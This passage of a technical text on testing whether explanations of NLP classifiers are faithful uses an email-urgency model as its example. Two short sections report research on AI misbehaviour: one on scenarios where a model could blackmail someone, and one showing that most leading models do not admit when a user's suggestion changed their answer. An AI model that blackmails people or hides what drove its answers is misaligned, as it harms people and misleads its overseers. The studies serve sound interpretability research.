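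The counts are only a rough measure of a word's effect. An insertion changes the prediction only in tweets that were already near the decision boundary, and each word was tested on a different set of 800 tweets. Comparing raw scores before and after the insertion would measure the effect in every tweet.

#### Repairing the classifier with marked words

Deleting "a" and "on" from all tweets would be the simplest repair, but Zhong and colleagues suspected that the classifier had many similar faults. They asked the experts to mark the smallest set of words that made each tweet aggressive. The experts found such words in 274 of the 329 aggression tweets. In the others, the aggression was clear only from context.

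The team then trained an LSTM with an attention layer, adding a penalty when its attention fell outside the marked words. If a tweet has $d$ marked words, the target attention $A^*$ is $1/d$ on each of them and zero elsewhere. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+4\,\mathrm{KL}(A^*\,\|\,A)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary training error, $A$ is the model's attention and KL measures how far $A$ is from the target. The next table again gives the number of changed predictions out of 800:

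| Inserted word | Convolutional network | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM trained with marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 26.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| on | 36.0 | 40.3 | 23.2 |
| into | 21.7 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| of | 19.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| da | 8.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |
| that | 7.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 |

The new model did better than the ordinary LSTM on all six words, but worse than the convolutional network on "da" and "that". For "a", most of the improvement over the convolutional network came from switching to an LSTM, while for "on", all of it came from the marked words. Zhong and colleagues also found that a marked word was the most influential one in 69 percent of the tweets that the new model labeled as aggression, compared with 54 percent for the convolutional network. The average F1 scores over the three classes were almost the same, at 69.8 and 69.4, so comparing them alone would not have shown this difference.

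### Comparing with a harmless edit

Any edit can change a model's output, even one that leaves the meaning intact. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed 14.1 percent of its answers, so the swap gave no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

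They recommend comparing each edit with a harmless edit of the same text. If $d$ is the size of the change in output, the quantity to test for text $x_i$ is

$$\Delta_i=d(x_i,\ x_i^{\text{targeted}})-d(x_i,\ x_i^{\text{harmless}})$$

If replacing "invoice" changes an email's score by 0.40 and replacing "hello" with "hi" changes it by 0.05, the first edit has an effect 0.35 larger than the second. The two edits should change a similar share of the words, because larger paraphrases have larger effects. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 percent of its answers when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent of its answers when they altered 60 percent of the tokens.

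Yang and colleagues used this method to repeat an earlier experiment on medical advice, which had found that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", in the smaller of two models. The method can detect strong effects. When asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87 percent of its answers after the gender was swapped. But the experiment had only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, so the tests could have missed moderate effects.

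The direction of the change is further evidence, because harmless edits tend to push scores both ways and partly cancel out. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the score for "professor", relative to "nurse", by about 0.5. The scores varied so widely that this rarely changed the answer. The share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases, so an analyst who counted only changed answers could have dismissed the effect.

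Inserted text can also have too *little* effect if it doesn't fit its surroundings. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in a language model's written reasoning, in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences from researchers, other models or other contexts had little effect on what the model eventually did, and it often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacement sentences that the model itself generated at the same point fitted better and changed its plans more often.

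### Inserting words to test internal features

Inserting words can also test whether a sparse autoencoder feature is named correctly, by measuring the feature's activation inside the model instead of the final prediction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers often find these by choosing features that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects only "wait" would also be chosen.

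Ma and colleagues compared each feature's highest activation in 64-token passages of reasoning and of ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these tokens into web text, for instance by putting three at the beginning or spreading them through the passage. They also inserted two-word and three-word sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

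They measured the result with Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the average activations with and without the insertion, divided by their pooled standard deviation. They classified each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion. The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset:

| Response to insertion | Cohen's $d$ | Required probability | Share of the 100 features |
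|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | Below 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | – | 10–55% |

Between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, therefore responded to a few inserted tokens, but this includes small responses. In two older Gemma models, at most 8 percent of the features had a large response. The comparison was with unedited text, not text with other words inserted, so the figures don't separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of inserting any tokens. Using the strongest of several responses also raises the figures somewhat.

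In one model, inserting a few tokens into web text closed only about a third of the gap with reasoning text for a typical feature. Median activation rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. Average activation rose from 417 to 550, nearly all the way to the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate the averages.

#### Paraphrases and counterexamples

Features with a negligible response might still represent reasoning, so Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 of them from each combination. Gemini proposed a description of what each feature detects, then wrote two kinds of text as possible counterexamples to the idea that the feature detects reasoning. The first kind matched the description but contained no reasoning, and it counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on real reasoning. The second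 kind paraphrased a reasoning passage that had strongly activated the feature, and it counted if the activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to a formal academic style, as in "We are given". They activated on text in that style even when it contained no reasoning, and did not activate on reasoning written in a different style.

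This is strong evidence that none of these features is a pure detector of reasoning, but pure detection is a demanding standard. A search that can make many attempts will find exceptions to most descriptions, and Gemini also made the final classification. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond to both a phrase and reasoning, or that many features could represent reasoning together. The method is a good way for an analyst of urgency scores to test a feature's name, but it doesn't test whether the feature drives the score.

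### Rewriting a text to change one property

An analyst can't test politeness or vagueness by inserting one word, but can have a language model rewrite the whole email with an instruction such as "make this polite and change nothing else". Language models still change other things, however. GPT-4o, for example, usually corrects the spelling whenever it rewrites a text. If the urgency model gives higher scores to hurried, misspelled emails, a polite rewrite will lower the score even when politeness has no effect.

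Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting the text twice. After making a rude email polite, the language model makes the polite version rude again, and the analyst compares the two rewrites with each other. Both have corrected spelling, so that change cancels out. Write $r_1(x)$ for a rewrite of $x$ that has the property and $r_0(x)$ for one that lacks it. The estimated effect of the property is

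$$
\delta(x)=\begin{cases}
f(r_1(r_0(x)))-f(r_0(x)) & \text{if } x \text{ has the property}\\
f(r_1(x))-f(r_0(r_1(x))) & \text{if it does not}
\end{cases}
$$

The analyst averages the change in the model's prediction over many texts. Separate averages for polite emails made rude and rude emails made polite are also useful, because the two kinds of rewrite can have different effects.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model. One review with added errors scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the errors and raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting that version to start with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest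 that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

Over the whole collection, the estimate from single rewrites became less accurate as the team added more errors, and so did a simple comparison of reviews with and without an initial vowel. The estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

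The double rewrite assumes that the unwanted changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the property. The first assumption fails if making an email rude adds threats and making it polite removes them. The difference between the two rewrites then includes the effect of the threats, and a third or fourth rewrite wouldn't help.

The same problem affects length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to study how reward models and chatbots acting as judges respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models preferred the list in 89.5 percent of pairs and the longer response in 60.1 percent. But in the paper's example of added length, the rewrite of a sentence about the benefits of exercise also adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a mention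 of the hormone cortisol, so a model that prefers the longer version may be responding to the extra detail.

Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length and complexity than simple comparisons had suggested. They concluded that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. One model had been trained to reduce that preference but had improved less than the simple comparison implied.

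The analyst should read a sample of the rewrites, since the formula can't show whether the language model misunderstood the instruction. *RewardExplainer* (2026) makes this check more systematic by having two language models grade each rewrite from 1 to 10, with high grades for adding or removing the target property while preserving the rest.

### Asking a language model what it relied on

A company that uses a language model to judge an email's urgency could ask the model which parts mattered. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are correct. They asked language models questions along with a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". Each model had to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

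To test whether the suggestion had mattered, they removed it and asked the question four more times. They called the suggestion influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once in the four runs without it. They called it not influential if the model gave a different answer even with the suggestion present, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the runs without it. They excluded cases where the model followed the suggestion at first and then gave the same answer in exactly two of the four runs.

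They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the influential suggestions that it named and the others that it correctly didn't name. Guessing at random gives 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows four of them, and one smaller open model before and after extra training:

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
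|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most of the leading models hardly ever mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned most of these suggestions, but it was nearly as likely to mention ones that had not changed its answer.

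The extra training, called CREDIT, uses the removal test to correct the model's own responses. It rewrites only the last line of each response, naming the suggestion if removing it would have changed the answer, and then trains the model on the corrected responses. On a smaller test set, this raised the scores of four open models from a range of 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training Qwen3-8B to mention the influence in its reasoning didn't carry over to the line that users see, where it still scored 0.50.

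Part of this gain requires no training, since a rule that names the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule can't help when the answer matches the suggestion, because the model might have given that answer anyway. In those cases, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77. The training also needs varied examples. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score for reporting its reliance on search results from 0.72 to 0.53.

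The removal test covers whole suggestions and passages, so a model that passes it could still name the wrong word in an email. It also classes a suggestion as not influential if it only reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway, as with the second of two deadlines. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend outside checks as well as the model's own statement, such as rerunning the model without each piece of information.

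## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it matches what the model does. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give an example where the two differ. The surname Kolstad occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A topic classifier trained on the collection has probably learned the name as a sign of electronics. An explanation method marked "Kolstad" as relevant in one post, but the human annotator did not. If the method were scored by its agreement with people, this would count as an error, although the method was probably right about the classifier.

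### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

The usual measures of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and $r$ for the words an explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

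Here $x\setminus r$ is the text without the chosen words, and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model's input is only those words. A good explanation has *high* comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives an email with two deadlines a 0.90 probability of being urgent, and either deadline is enough for that prediction:

| Words the explanation picks | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
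|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both deadlines | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| One deadline | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "courier" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness alone can't distinguish an explanation that misses the second deadline from one that names an irrelevant word. Sufficiency can.

For methods that give every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words, average the results, and compare them with a random ranking. Their formulas use the model's probabilities but also work with its raw scores, which are more informative when the model is nearly certain.

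Papers describe sufficiency and comprehensiveness differently, so readers should check the formulas in each one. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) gives the same formulas as the benchmark, but its text describes sufficiency as the result of removing the top words and comprehensiveness as the result of removing everything else.

On the benchmark, attention weights matched the human evidence better than LIME on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, attention scored 0.42 for agreement with the human evidence and LIME scored 0.28, while their comprehensiveness scores were 0.13 and 0.19. Some of LIME's advantage in comprehensiveness may come from the test itself, since both LIME and the test remove words and measure how the output changes.

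Both measures also depend on how the model handles text with words removed, and sufficiency is especially sensitive to this because it may leave only a word or two. In the earlier example about Tesla, the model was more confident when given only "did" than when given the full question. That gives "did" a sufficiency of −0.13, which looks better than a perfect score of 0, but the word doesn't explain how the model reached its original answer.

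### Joined documents and grammatical agreement

Another way to test an explanation method is to build texts in which the location of the evidence is known. Poerner and colleagues shuffled the sentences from a test set of posts, joined them in groups of ten, and ran a classifier on these hybrid texts. If the classifier labels a hybrid text "electronics", the evidence should lie in a sentence from an electronics post. The method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest is in such a sentence.

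One test used newsgroup posts on 20 topics and positive and negative Yelp reviews. In a separate grammar test, an LSTM read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. An explanation method scored a hit if the word it ranked most important was the verb's subject. In "the link provided by the editor above", the method should choose "link" rather than "editor".

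The table gives the share of hits for an LSTM and a convolutional network. DeepLIFT is similar to relevance propagation but explains the difference from a baseline. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that runs the model on passages of one to six words.

| Method | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, newsgroups | LSTM, subject of verb | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
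| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Deleting one word | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
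| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across tasks and networks. LIMSSE did best on most of the hybrid texts but poorly on grammar, because a six-word passage often can't contain both the subject and the place where the verb goes. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have scored 0.66, almost the same as LIMSSE. On Yelp, deleting single words from the convolutional network's input did worse than choosing at random. A likely reason is that the reviews contain redundant words of praise.

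The known answers are only approximately right. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and "few" is reasonable evidence for a plural verb even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute numbers.

The newsgroup test has a more serious weakness when the concern is topical vocabulary. A list of words typical of electronics posts would also score many hits, even if it were made without running the classifier. The test shows that a method can find the right part of a text, but not that it can distinguish the topic words the model uses from those it ignores.

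### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid this problem by controlling what the model learns. They invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, insert them into copies of real texts, and label each copy according to its tokens. They then train a model on the original data plus these copies, which make the dataset 20 percent larger.

They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label, and neither token predicts it alone.

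Two checks establish that the model relies on the planted tokens. First, it must label nearly all new texts containing the shortcut correctly, and its accuracy was never below 99.7 percent. Second, a model trained only on the original data must do no better than chance on the same texts, and it scored 50 percent. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so a faithful method should rank the planted tokens at the top.

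The measure is precision, the share of the top one or two words that belong to the shortcut. Each figure below is an average over nine combinations of three datasets and three shortcuts, with the lowest and highest results in brackets:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) |
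| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input directly past that layer, make its gradients less noisy. Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced precision from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative entries cancel.

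A method that did well on an easy shortcut could do poorly on a harder one. With the LSTM, gradient times input always found the token in a single-token shortcut, but its precision on long film reviews fell to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token. On comments labeled for toxicity, someone ranking words by the length of the LSTM's gradient would have had to read an average of 26 words down the list to find both tokens.

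These results come from one training run per model, and a planted token that always gives the label is a much stronger signal than most real ones. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, add that a model may work differently on texts with a planted shortcut than on ordinary ones. A company can still sensibly use the test to choose a method by adding an invented token to some of its training emails, training a copy of the LSTM, and checking which method finds the token.

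### Retraining after removal

When accuracy falls after an analyst removes the words an explanation ranks highest, either those words mattered or the model handles damaged texts poorly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the second effect can be large. Their image classifier had 76.7 percent accuracy on normal photographs. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a new classifier trained on such images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

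ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the top-ranked features from both the training and the test data, trains a new model, and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, removing these features should reduce accuracy faster than removing features at random.

Retraining a model without certain features doesn't measure how much the original model relied on them. Suppose the urgency LSTM uses only deadlines, but "courier" also predicts the staff's labels. If the analyst removes the deadlines and trains a new LSTM, it can learn to use "courier" and stay fairly accurate. The deadlines would then look unimportant, even though the original model depended on them entirely.

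Madsen and colleagues reduce this problem by recalculating the ranking after each round. Once the deadlines are gone, a faithful method should rank "courier" highly for the new model, and the next round removes it. They masked another 10 percent of the words each time and reported how much faster performance fell than with random masking. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means that performance dropped immediately to the level of a model with every word masked. For an LSTM with attention, the scores were:

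| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Hospital notes, diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 15.7 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 66.5 |
| Length of the gradient | 7.6 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 57.4 |
| Gradient times input | 28.0 | 28.4 | −10.7 | 33.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | −13.9 | 11.4 |

No method was best in every test. Integrated gradients did worse than random on SNLI with the LSTM but scored 56.7, the best result, with the transformer RoBERTa.

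Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, which contradicts several earlier papers. But a method scores well on their test if it finds words that a new model needs to predict the *label*. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already found that attention tends to fall on such words, so both results could hold even if the original LSTM's predictions depend on something else. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test evaluates a type of model rather than one trained copy. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes the related point that ROAR concerns the model's accuracy and not any specific prediction.

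Removal can also leak the label. If a method masks "bad" in every negative review, the reviews that still contain "bad" are all positive, and a new model can learn this. The leak can only make a method look worse than it is.

### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

Kamp and colleagues studied what explanation methods highlight when nothing in the text predicts the label. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and assigned labels at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on this data, ten times each. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new sequences.

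For each of six explanation methods, the team recorded the position of the top token in every test sequence. If a method is unbiased, the top token should appear in each of the 20 positions equally often. The team measured how far each method's results were from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for the kinds of token.

Plain gradients were usually the most biased by position. On the full stops and commas, their distance from an even spread was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, and in ModernBERT they gave much more weight to the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients were more even across positions (0.11 and 0.16) but gave more weight to full stops than to commas in ModernBERT. BERT's explanations were less biased towards particular tokens, while ModernBERT's were less biased towards particular positions on two of the three datasets and equally biased on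 the third.

Some of this bias may be real behaviour of the models. A network trained on random labels still gives slightly different outputs for different sequences, and those differences could depend on the first token. But six methods applied to the same network placed the important tokens in different positions, so the network can't be the only source of the bias. The method that differed most from the others was also furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons for position and four of six for kinds of token.

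Comprehensiveness and sufficiency didn't reveal the problem. Both were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing. High comprehensiveness would have indicated that the model had found some accidental pattern, but we can infer little about the explanation from a score near zero.

In a further experiment, the models learned a real task, detecting causal statements, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, which the team arranged in every possible order. Every sentence in a positive text contained a causal statement, so the top word should have come from each sentence position a third of the time. For BERT, the methods chose it slightly more often from the last sentence. The biases were much smaller than on the random sequences.

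Plain gradients on BERT did well with planted shortcuts and badly with random labels, so a method can be good at finding a strong signal and still produce a convincing ranking when there is no signal. For the urgency model, the analyst can train a copy on emails with shuffled labels and apply the same explanation method to it. If the opening words of the email rank highest for both models, their high rank in the real explanation means little.

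### Importance and direction

An explanation can be right about which features matter but wrong about whether they raise or lower the score. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measure the two separately, using sparse autoencoder features rather than words. They trained two small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, which came from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then used SHAP and other methods to divide each classifier's output among the features.

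The true effects were measured by changing one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recording how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved. The table shows how closely each method's averages over 2,000 sentences correlated with these effects across 116 features. Importance ignores the sign of the effect, and direction includes it. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

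| Classifier and method | Correlation for importance | Correlation for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP (same result for both gradient methods) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear: the classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP therefore gave modest information about importance and none about direction. For the small network, the three attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

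Part of the failure on direction follows from the averaging. For a linear classifier, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar z_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $\bar z_j$ is its average activation in the sentences under study, and $\mu_j$ is its average in a background sample. Both sets of sentences came from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely a matter of chance. The weights don't have this problem, which may be why they did better on direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP values for individual sentences, considering only active features, the correlation for direction was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averages. That is better but still weak.

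The setup also makes low correlations likely because SHAP explained the small classifiers, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A perfect explanation of a classifier could still fail this test if GPT-2 uses the features differently. The results cover only one model, one layer and one task.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting a sentiment word or adding a clause that expressed sentiment. They scored how well the attributions picked out the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. If this holds for other models, adding a deadline to an email would identify the features that respond to deadlines better than removing one would.

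### Faithfulness as agreement and validity

Andreas Madsen, the first author of the retraining study, is also among the authors of a broader argument against explaining models after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, define faithfulness by two conditions. Under agreement, the explanation must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. With $\widehat{\Delta f}$ for the predicted change in score, $\Delta f$ for the observed one and $\xi$ for the largest acceptable error,

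$$|\Delta f-\widehat{\Delta f}|\le\xi$$

Under validity, the change must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.

Suppose an attribution gives "by tomorrow" a share of 1.7 and "courier" a share of 0.5, and the analyst will accept an error of 0.2. The explanation passes for "by tomorrow" if masking that phrase lowers the score by 1.6, and fails for "courier" if masking that word changes nothing. But if the LSTM never saw masked emails in training, neither result is valid. Faithfulness is defined for a particular kind of change, so an explanation can be faithful for masking but not for replacement.

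The Guide Labs team argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that a model's response to a missing word is meaningful or that a gradient is a good guide to the effect of a large change. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders with different random starts find different features in the same model. They point out that two models with the same accuracy can work in different ways, so even a faithful explanation depends on which model training happened to produce.

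They propose building the explanation into the model instead. Their language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word gives it the kind of input it was trained on. It also passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts, whose contributions, plus an unexplained remainder, add up exactly to the score. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

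This argument is strong for a company about to train a new model, but weaker as a case against explaining an existing one. The team accept that such methods can succeed in principle, and that fine-tuning on masked text can make them valid. Tests with planted shortcuts show that they can also succeed in practice. On BERT, the length of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests. Anyone can also check whether an explanation matches an existing model by using it to predict the effect of an edit, then making the edit. For example, replacing "by tomorrow" with "at some point" still leaves an ordinary email, which avoids most of the problem with masks.

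If one urgency model uses "invoice" and another uses "overdue", faithful explanations of them should differ. Such differences are therefore also weaker evidence against the explanations than they first seem. They are a problem only for someone who wants a single explanation of every model the company might train.

Building concepts into a model doesn't guarantee that their names are accurate. In an example from the Guide Labs report, a concept named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The name would mislead a reader even though the concept's contribution to the score would be exact.

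### What to report

Because results depend so much on the setup, an explanation is hard to interpret without a description of how the analyst produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. The table adapts its main points to the urgency model and adds the edits:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The LSTM in use since March, not a retrained copy, and the emails it learned from |
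| Score | The raw score for "urgent", before softmax |
| Units and baseline | Whole words, compared with vectors of zeros |
| Texts | 10,000 emails from this year, with the 500 highest and 500 lowest scores, after removing duplicates |
| Edits | Every replacement tried, how many emails it changed, and the average change in score |

The checklist also includes the number of random samples, the random seeds, the results of any sanity checks, and the known ways the method fails in that setting.

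These details also help when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same score for the same units, then comparing their baselines and how they remove words, and then rerunning each with more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

The list of edits should include the ones that didn't change the model's score. If an analyst tries forty replacements and reports only the three that changed it, a reader can't tell whether those three reflect how the model works or are the largest of forty chance fluctuations.
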